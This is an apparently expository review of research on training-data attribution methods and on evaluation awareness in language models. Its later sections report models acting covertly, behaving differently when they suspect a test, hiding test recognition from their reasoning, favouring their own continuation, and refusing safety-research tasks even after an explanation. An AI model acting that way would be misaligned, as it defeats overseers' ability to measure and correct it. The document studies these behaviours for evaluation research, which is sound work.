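Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain the idea. Instead of removing an example, imagine giving it slightly more weight in training, and work out how the best parameters would shift. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z for a model with parameters θ. Let J(θ) be the average loss over all n examples, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. If example z gets extra weight ε, training minimises

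$$J(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

At the new minimum θ(ε), the slope in every direction is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same push moves the parameters further where the loss is nearly flat. Since each example originally has weight 1/n, removing z means setting ε to −1/n. For any quantity f that the developer can calculate from the model, such as the log probability of a harmful reply, the estimated effect of removal is

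$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A model with one parameter is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose it predicts y as θx, the loss is half the squared error, and the training data are the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (2, 4) and (1, 7). The last pair looks like a mistake, because θ = 2 fits the others exactly. The best fit to all four is θ̂ = Σxy/Σx² = 25/10 = 2.5. The Hessian is the average of x², also 2.5, and the gradient on the suspicious pair is −1 × (7 − 2.5) = −4.5. The formula predicts that removing this pair will change θ by

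$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{2.5} \times (-4.5) = -0.45$$

Retraining on the other three gives 18/9 = 2, a change of −0.5, so the estimate is fairly good. It is worse for either of the (2, 4) pairs, where it predicts a change of 0.2 and the actual change after retraining is 0.33. In this model, the true effect is always the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of Σx², which is 0.1 for the suspicious pair and 0.4 for each (2, 4) pair. The approximation is good when no single example has much weight in the fit, which is probably true of most documents in a large corpus.

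### A different quantity from retraining

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one. Both conditions hold for regression but usually fail for large networks. Developers often stop training early, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the starting point. The Hessian may then have no inverse. It is also very large, with about 15 quadrillion entries for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Researchers therefore use a simplified version and add a constant, called damping, to make it invertible.

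Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement with retraining to five sources:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, but the formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their old values.
- If the model has not reached a minimum, further training would change it even with no example removed.
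- The formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.
- The calculation of the inverse is only approximate.

In their experiments, the last two mattered much less than the others. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula is a reasonably accurate estimate of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ is the trained model, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

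$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta^{s}) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^2$$

where D_i measures how far the prediction on example i has moved from the trained model's, and λ is the damping. In other words, it makes the trained model worse at example z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. This is more like an unlearned model than a retrained one.

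To compare the two quantities, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the data for several networks that recognise handwritten digits. The table shows how the formula's estimates of the change in test loss correlated with three measured versions of that change:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
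| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, correlations between about -0.44 and 0.44 can easily arise by chance, so the researchers learned little or nothing from the estimates about retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as a new gold standard for influence functions, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adopts it for language models. The PBRF is a useful target for improving the approximation. But agreement with it cannot establish that influence functions are a good surrogate for retraining, because the researchers derived the PBRF from what the formula already calculates. Bae and colleagues accept that the PBRF and retraining can give different results, and argue that many uses, such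 as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on exact retraining.

### Random seeds as noise in the reference

Some of the disagreement may come from retraining rather than the formula, because each random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a training run) gives a different model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of results. An example might make the results vary much more without changing their average. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence estimates vary too. One training example had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late.

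If a developer retrains once without an example, the new model may differ from the old one because the example is gone or because training is random. Suppose the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 1, and randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 to each measurement. Even perfect influence estimates would have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + 25) ≈ 0.20 with the measured effects. Averaging each measurement over 50 random seeds reduces the error variance from 25 to 0.5, which raises the highest possible correlation to 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.82.

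Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran such a check on two influence methods that compress gradients to save storage, their own LoRIF and the earlier LoGRA. They took 1,024 Wikipedia passages and picked 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the passages and 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the chosen passages each time, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, so subtracting one model's loss from another's cancelled much of the randomness. The researchers then averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds.

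For each of 487 test passages, the researchers ranked the 50 removals by predicted effect and by measured effect. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means that LoRIF puts two random examples in the right order about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The true agreement may be somewhat better, because 50 seeds do not remove all the noise. The published confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.41 reflects only the variation between test passages. All 487 passages share the same 50 removals, and a different 50 might give a noticeably different result.

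This check would be much harder on a realistic corpus. If an example's effect shrinks in proportion to its share of the data while the noise stays the same, a corpus 100 times larger needs 10,000 times as many seeds for the same relative precision. For most single documents in a large model's training data, retraining without the document is probably too noisy to serve as a reference, even where it is feasible.

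Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, avoid the noise by choosing a narrower reference. They fix one training run, leave an example out of a single step, and replay everything after it. For GPT-2, their step-by-step estimates had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 with this reference. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but 0.28 at the highest, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate. An earlier version, which assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one the developers had used, did only about half as well. This reference suits a developer investigating a particular model, but it doesn't predict the result of a new run with a different seed.

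### Retraining on random subsets

Removing many examples at once produces effects that are easier to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a common test of this kind. A researcher draws random subsets S₁, S₂, … of the training data, trains a model on each, and measures a quantity f, such as how well the model predicts a test passage. If τ_i is the influence score of example i, positive when the example should raise f, the predicted result for a subset is the sum of its members' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted results:

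$$\text{LDS} = \operatorname{rankcorr}\Big(f(\theta_{S_m}),\ \sum_{i \in S_m}\tau_i\Big)$$

Li and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half of 232,585 training passages, and averaged five models per subset to reduce noise. Their best results for several methods were:

| Method | LDS | Time to score 487 test passages |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (a closer approximation of the Hessian) | 0.39 | 20 hours |
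| LoRIF | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 241 seconds |
| Gradients without a Hessian | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal values | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

The Hessian makes a large difference, since the method that omits it scores far lower than LoGRA with the same amount of stored data. But even the best score is modest, and the LDS can miss the effect of removing a fact that many documents state. If ten documents state it, a random half of the data leaves out all ten only about once in 1,024 draws, so a test with 100 subsets will probably not include one where the fact is completely missing.

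Repeated retraining takes too much compute for larger models, so researchers often replace the linear datamodeling score (LDS) with a surrogate called the tail-patch test. They train the finished model for one more step on the training examples with the highest influence scores and see whether the behaviour becomes more likely. On GPT-2 small, methods with a higher LDS generally had higher tail-patch scores. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also checks the test against full retraining without the top-scoring examples. Li and colleagues then relied on the test for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, where nobody had compared it with retraining. The test also measures the effect of seeing an example again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it.

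### Whether high scores find the right data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created cases where they already knew which data mattered. They trained one GPT-2 model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences their filter had found with a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun. They kept only the test questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not, so the removed sentences must have mattered as a group, apart from chance differences between the two runs. They then checked whether influence methods gave those sentences the highest scores.

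The results varied widely by property. In models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method's ten highest-scoring sentences had the right property up to 86 per cent of the time for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives and 35 per cent for facts such as the capital of Poland. BM25, a simple keyword search, found reflexives perfectly but did worse than influence functions on most other properties.

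A sentence without the property may still be a correct answer. Many of these sentences were related, and "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, most of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have influenced the model, but they would be little help to someone looking for the source of a false claim. The researchers trained with only one seed, so some of the differences between properties may be due to chance.

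### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

A more direct test is to remove the examples with extreme scores and retrain. Li and colleagues did this for ten test passages. Removing the 1 per cent of training data that LoRIF scored as most helpful for a passage raised the model's perplexity on it, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, by 2.9. Removing the least helpful 1 per cent lowered perplexity by 0.7, even though the model then trained for fewer steps. For large groups of examples, the scores therefore correctly predicted whether removal would raise or lower perplexity. The experiment did not include random deletions, so it does not show how much of the rise came from having less data.

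In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results for broader behaviours. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and ranked the training examples by how much each should make a model more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5 per cent at either end of the ranking, or doubling their weight, had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction.

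They also changed what the examples taught by keeping each question and replacing its answer. This had a large effect, larger than that of rewriting random examples. In another experiment, they measured refusals of harmful requests. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
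|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that should strengthen refusal made the model slightly less safe, and deleting either group gave the same score. Differences of two or three points could be chance, but they don't support the predictions. Rewriting answers to comply did serious damage even when the examples were chosen at random, and more when the influence function selected them. Luo and colleagues note that rewriting is a different intervention from the reweighting the formula describes. Their result shows that influence scores can be used to choose good examples to rewrite, but it doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour.

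Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report a similar failure. They tried many attribution methods to find the fine-tuning data behind habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, but removing that data and retraining often changed the habit very little. This is still disputed, at least for bold text, because a reader who attempted a quick replication found that removing the bold formatting from the right data did help.

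These results may be compatible. Li and colleagues measured how well a model predicted one passage, and a fairly small part of the corpus may strongly affect that prediction. Thousands of examples can contribute to a general habit such as refusing, and a model may already have the habit before fine-tuning. Deleting a few per cent of the fine-tuning data then leaves many other sources of the habit in place.

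### Candidates for review and claims about causes

Weak agreement with retraining is often good enough when a person will check the results. Suppose 100 sentences in a corpus of 5 million state a fact. Someone reading at random would find one every 50,000 sentences on average, so a list of ten containing two or three of them helps a lot, and the reader can ignore the rest. Li and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, judge the top training example LoRIF found for each of 1,000 replies from a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge rated 39 per cent of these examples as closely related or nearly identical to the question and answer, and 18 per cent as completely irrelevant.

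The best method for tracing harmful replies to training data may not be one that predicts the result of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of three models and tried to find them from the models' harmful replies. With a classic influence function, at most 3.5 per cent of the ten highest-scoring examples were planted. With RepT, which compares the model's internal values and their gradients but does not estimate the effect of removing data, at least 99 per cent were. The planted examples may have been unusually easy to find, because they were all of one kind and very different from the harmless data around them.

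A claim that a behaviour would disappear without certain data needs much stronger evidence, because nobody can verify it by reading the examples. A company might use such a claim to blame a data supplier, or to assure a regulator that it has fixed a fault. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want. The methods' estimates correlate too weakly with the results of retraining to rule this out. To support the claim, the developer would have to delete the suspected examples, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those from random deletions of the same size. This is often practical if the examples were introduced during fine-tuning.

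Influence scores are also a doubtful guide to choosing future training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. It argues that attribution is most useful for explaining why some data helped.

### Effects that come from groups

Even perfect leave-one-out estimates could miss the cause of a behaviour. If ten documents teach a model the same dangerous procedure, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other nine remain. All ten would get scores near zero, although together they are the whole cause.

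The regression example has a mild version of this problem. Removing one of the (2, 4) pairs raises θ by 0.33, but removing both raises it by 2, from 2.5 to 4.5. That is three times the sum of the separate effects, because each pair had been limiting the influence of the mistaken one. The influence formula predicts that removing both will raise θ by only 0.4, a fifth of the true effect. Bae and colleagues likewise found that the error from the straight-line approximation grew sharply as they removed more examples from a network's training data.

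*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of repetition. The researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and varied how many documents stated each one. The TRAK method found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when only one stated the fact, but found fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when 50 did. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

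Much of this failure came from the methods rather than from repetition itself. Influence methods usually calculate gradients from the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds −log(p/(1 − p)), by

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

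When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p reduces the signal from the word that states the fact to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate set of real facts, they deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained with eight seeds. For TRAK, at the largest number of deletions, accuracy fell by 40 per cent with log-odds, compared with 8 per cent without.

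Even with better scores, researchers still have to choose which group of examples to remove. A corpus of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, and a behaviour may remain after researchers remove every obvious candidate. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model trained on the full corpus learned roughly 660 of the facts that the corpus supported. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. A model trained on the filtered corpus did not know 261 of these facts but still knew roughly 400, perhaps because it could infer them from other text or because the filter had missed some sentences.

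Data Shapley, a method from game theory, credits each example with its average effect when added to many different subsets of the training data. This divides credit more fairly among ten documents that say the same thing, and may suit a company that wants to pay its data suppliers. A safety team, however, usually wants to know whether removing a whole source would stop the behaviour. The ideal reference for that question is a model retrained without the source, with the remaining training stages in the same order. A team that already suspects a particular website or batch of synthetic conversations can run this test on a smaller model without calculating any influence scores.

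## Behaviour in tests in place of behaviour in use

Developers can check an influence estimate by retraining a small model and comparing the results, but they have no such check for how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. To find out whether a model would sabotage its work, for example, evaluators give it a task in a simulated office, with an opportunity for sabotage, and record what it does. The model's behaviour in this simulation is the surrogate. The ideal reference is its behaviour in the same situation with no sign of a test, and the target outcome is misconduct in real use.

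The surrogate can mislead if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises the test as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share u of the cases where it suspects nothing, and in a share v of the cases where it suspects a test. It has this suspicion in a share p of the evaluators' scenarios and, mistakenly, in a share q of real tasks. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings and the tasks are otherwise alike, then

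$$\text{rate in tests} - \text{rate in real use} = (p-q)(v-u)$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 50 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real tasks, it misbehaves in 12.5 per cent of tests and 18.5 per cent of real tasks. Frequent suspicion during tests is a problem only if the model is suspicious less often in real use and its suspicion changes how it behaves.

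### Training against covert actions

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained language models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they work for. The trained models took fewer covert actions in tests, but they also mentioned more often, in the reasoning they wrote before answering, that they might be in a test.

The second change makes the first hard to interpret. If u stays at 20 per cent and v at 5 per cent, and training only raises p from 10 to 60 per cent, the rate of covert actions in tests falls from 18.5 to 11 per cent, although the model is just as likely as before to act covertly when it suspects nothing. Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test would not solve this, because training has changed which runs those are, just as a drug changes which patients have a good surrogate value.

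To test whether awareness caused part of the fall, Schoen and colleagues edited the model's written reasoning, inserting or removing statements about being in a test, and let the model continue from there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that these edits changed the rate of covert actions. The edits leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the change in rate cannot come from a difference in the model's general willingness to act covertly. Awareness therefore probably accounts for some of the fall, but the edits do not show that it accounts for all of it.

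Editing can also introduce errors. An inserted sentence may hint at what the evaluator wants, which would exaggerate the effect of awareness. Removing a sentence may leave the recognition intact, which would understate it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found the second problem in models trained to use type hints (notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They regenerated parts of one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used more type hints in tests, with a gap of 7 per cent. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 per cent.

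### Disagreement over the size of the effect

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted and removed statements about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom (*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*) found that models that mention a test often behave more safely.

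The correlation Aranguri and Bloom found could arise even if awareness had no effect. A blatantly harmful request is easy to recognise as a test and also easy to refuse, so refusals would tend to occur alongside mentions of testing. Edits avoid this problem because the researcher decides where the statement appears. But they measure the effect of the words, and Montoya and colleagues' models changed their behaviour without the words. Knecht and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the statement itself matters little in those models, but weaker evidence that recognising a test matters little. Models may also have less room to change their behaviour when answering a question than during a long task with chances to act covertly.

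Averages over several models can hide large effects. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* tested a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) with a notice that safety researchers were about to review the response. With this notice, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, became 22 points more likely, so the average fell by only 6 points. For the prompts in this comparison, neither model's reasoning referred to the evaluation.

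A model may comply more when it expects safety researchers to read the answer, possibly because it treats the harm as hypothetical. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, give examples in which a model carried out a harmful task after reasoning that the request was only for analysis. They also altered models' internal numerical values to make them more or less aware of testing. Increasing awareness turned a refusal into compliance in one example, and reducing it did so in another.

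So v − u can be positive or negative, and evaluators cannot assume that awareness of being tested makes a model look safer than it is. For a model that reacts as Opus 4.7 did, a recognisable test would exaggerate how often it helps with harmful requests. The studies' findings may all be correct for the models and tasks they examined, but none provides a correction that evaluators could apply to a new model.

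### Counting what models mention

Developers usually estimate p by having a second language model search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test. The frequency of these mentions is a surrogate for recognition, and it has risen in several models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Mentions can rise without training against covert actions. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* notes that Aranguri and Bloom found nearly twice as many mentions in OLMo 3.1 as in OLMo 3, although the two models differ only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.

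A falling count is harder to read. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Claude, and Donnelly and colleagues give the figures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The second row suggests that the newer model was much better at recognising tests but mentioned them less, whereas the first row alone would suggest that awareness had fallen by four fifths. The second row is not proof, because the question itself raises a possibility that the model may not have considered during the task.

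The measured rate of awareness also depends on how much of the reasoning an evaluator can see. *Value Leakage* (2026) compares the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with summaries of it. Clear signs of awareness appeared in 5.1 per cent of the full texts and 2.6 per cent of the summaries, and weak signs appeared in 53 per cent of the full texts and 29 per cent of the summaries. An outside evaluator who receives only summaries would report about half the rate that a developer who sees the full reasoning would.

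Models do not always write down that they recognise a test, so researchers have looked for signs of recognition in their activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. It used the activations from each prompt to calculate a score meant to separate tests from ordinary use. At each model's best layer, a random user conversation scored as more like ordinary use than a random test question more than 70 per cent of the time. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness of being tested.

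The internal score did not predict which prompts would lead to a mention. The rank correlation between the score and mentions did not exceed 0.19 in any layer of any model. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no higher than one obtained from a random direction in the activations. This could mean that models recognise many tests without mentioning it. But the score may also reflect differences in style between user conversations and benchmark questions, which a model can represent without inferring why somebody is asking.

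Donnelly and colleagues tried to settle this by building a model that showed when it recognised a test. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its final answer whenever it did so, and to leave both the sign and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then applied three kinds of detector to the model's activations from before the sign appeared. None could reliably predict which answers would contain it.

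This is discouraging, because the model relied on cues that should have been easy to find. But those cues were mostly the format of exam questions. With no system prompt, the sign appeared in 90.8 per cent of answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz, and in none of the answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. The result is therefore better evidence of how well detectors work when a model recognises a quiz than when it recognises a staged temptation.

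Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. Anthropic was less concerned in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Sonnet 5. The model mentioned testing significantly more than earlier ones did, and its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects". In terms of the formula, p is high but v − u is small, so the tests would be usable if the estimate of v − u is sound.

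### Steering towards ordinary use

One way to estimate v − u is activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it runs. If steering could remove the model's belief that it is being tested, its behaviour would show what it would have done without that belief.

Heidari and colleagues describe a recipe that they took from Hua and colleagues. It uses 16 pairs of short prompts. One member of each pair states that the model is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Let a(x) be the activations at the last token of prompt x. The steering direction is the average difference,

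$$v_{\text{steer}} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right]$$

scaled to a chosen length. Adding it should make the model process a prompt more as it would in ordinary use, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

Hua and colleagues checked the method on a model in which they had planted a habit. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* explains that they had trained the model on invented documents to believe that it should write type hints during evaluations. They therefore knew how the model behaved in ordinary use, which evaluators of a commercial model do not. Steering the model towards ordinary use reduced the type hints, so in this case the surrogate moved closer to the model's known behaviour in ordinary use.

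That is direct evidence, but for a narrow class of intervention. The model had learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test, and the habit was harmless and easy to count. A commercial model may recognise a test from many faint cues spread over a long task, and a single direction may not capture them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that steering a model of this kind increased the behaviour associated with tests without a matching increase in mentions of testing. A developer therefore cannot confirm that steering has removed awareness by checking that the model no longer mentions testing.

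Anthropic used steering to inhibit Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder about this in real use. If the second explanation is right, q is nearly as high as p and the tests were accurate. Mowshowitz comments that this should not be very hard to check.

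### When opposite steering gives the same result

Adding a pattern to a model's activations may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness. Researchers can detect this with a negative control, a comparison without the supposed cause. If the effect still appears, something else produced it.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) shows why such controls are needed. The researchers asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered twice on the same data, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model argued both times for the system it was playing.

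Some models wrote that the question might be a test, so the researchers steered two of them in both directions:

| Model | Steering | Self-preservation rate | Outputs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | none | 56.7% | 0.8% |
| | less awareness | 56.2% | 0.7% |
| | more awareness | 39.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | none | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| | less awareness | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| | more awareness | 27.0% | 1.3% |

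Nemotron's results look like an effect of awareness. Steering the model toward awareness lowered the rate, while steering it away had little effect, perhaps because it had too little awareness to begin with. In Qwen3-30B, however, the rate fell when the researchers steered in either direction. If awareness made this model hide its bias, steering it away from awareness should have raised the rate.

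Chance may explain much of this. The unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points over five runs, so its average has a standard error of about 6.7 points. The falls were 10.8 and 6.2 points. Migliarini and colleagues urge caution for this reason.

Steering may also have damaged the model's judgement. A scenario counts towards the self-preservation rate only if the model gives one particular answer in each of two roles, so a model that answered at random would have a rate of 25 per cent. The two steered rates lie on either side of that figure. General damage can lower the rate. When the researchers rounded the parameters of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, to four bits, its rate fell from 66 to 42 per cent, although rounding has no particular connection with awareness. One could test this explanation for Qwen3-30B by counting how often it argued against itself in both roles. It did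 so in 1 per cent of scenarios without steering, and random answers would raise that to 25 per cent.

Nemotron's apparently clean result raises a similar doubt. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the share of outputs that mention a test by 4.4 percentage points, but lowered the self-preservation rate by 16.8 points. Even if every additional mention marked a changed decision, the mentions would explain only 4.4 points of that fall. Either steering made the model aware of the test far more often than its outputs mention, or it also lowered the rate in some other way.

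The experiment lacks a control that steers with a random direction of the same length. If this lowered the rate as much, the original fall would not be evidence about awareness. A direction for an unrelated idea, such as the formality of writing, would be a stricter control, because random directions may disturb a model less than meaningful ones do. Migliarini and colleagues accurately conclude that they found no evidence that awareness distorts their measurements, but without these controls the experiment could not have provided much evidence either way.

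### Tasks taken from real use

Evaluators can also try to remove the cues that reveal a test, instead of suppressing the model's recognition of them, which brings p closer to q. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that assist with research inside an AI company would sabotage safety work. The tests used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of every action the tested model takes. Its scenarios were often implausible, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers therefore recreated the environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by inspecting the requests that the real product sends.

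They checked the result against logs of staff at their own institute using Claude Code. They had a language model summarise the task in each log, then ran those tasks in the simulation. They then showed models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from an evaluation. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

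This is a strong check of the surroundings, because any difference the models could find would have to be there. Souly and colleagues call awareness that comes from the surroundings environment-driven. The check does not cover task-driven awareness, which comes from what the model has to do. The sabotage scenarios were invented, not taken from the logs, and the models could still distinguish them from real sessions, often citing an unusually sensitive situation or high stakes.

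The remaining problem may be larger. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. Souly and colleagues reply that a model would be just as suspicious of such a task if it came up in real work. If so, p and q are both high and the test is still representative. But researchers cannot confirm this from the logs, because such tasks rarely appear there.

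The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested. A language model had flagged a few sessions, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms. This is only modest evidence of safety, for two reasons besides awareness. First, the researchers had no real case of sabotage to test whether their grader would catch one. Second, the model running each scenario could go back and try again if the tested model became suspicious, so the final attempts were partly selected for showing no suspicion. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor in current models. They also report rates averaged over all attempts, in which the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1 per cent of cases when it reasoned first, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent.

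In the scenarios, both models frequently refused to help with safety research, for example when it would reduce a model's autonomy. Institute staff met the same refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format the scenario descriptions, and declined a programming task that involved misleading models about whether they were in a test. It agreed to the programming task after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. Two incidents are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the simulation did not produce the refusals.

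### Comparison with records of real use

Logs can also supply the target outcome, at least for misconduct that is common and visible. The fullest example is OpenAI's comparison of misconduct rates in simulated conversations with rates after release. It needs no estimate of awareness, since any effect of awareness is already part of the gap between the predicted and actual rates. But the method works poorly for covert actions, because reviewers can only count misconduct they recognise in the logs. Ordinary work also offers few opportunities for serious sabotage.

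Records are more useful for estimating q, which most reports of evaluation awareness leave out. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often the ordinary version of Qwen3.5-27B wrote that somebody might be testing it:

| Source of prompts | Replies that mention a possible test |
|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (staged temptations at work) | 13.5% |
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 9.5% |
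| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 7.5% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.5% |

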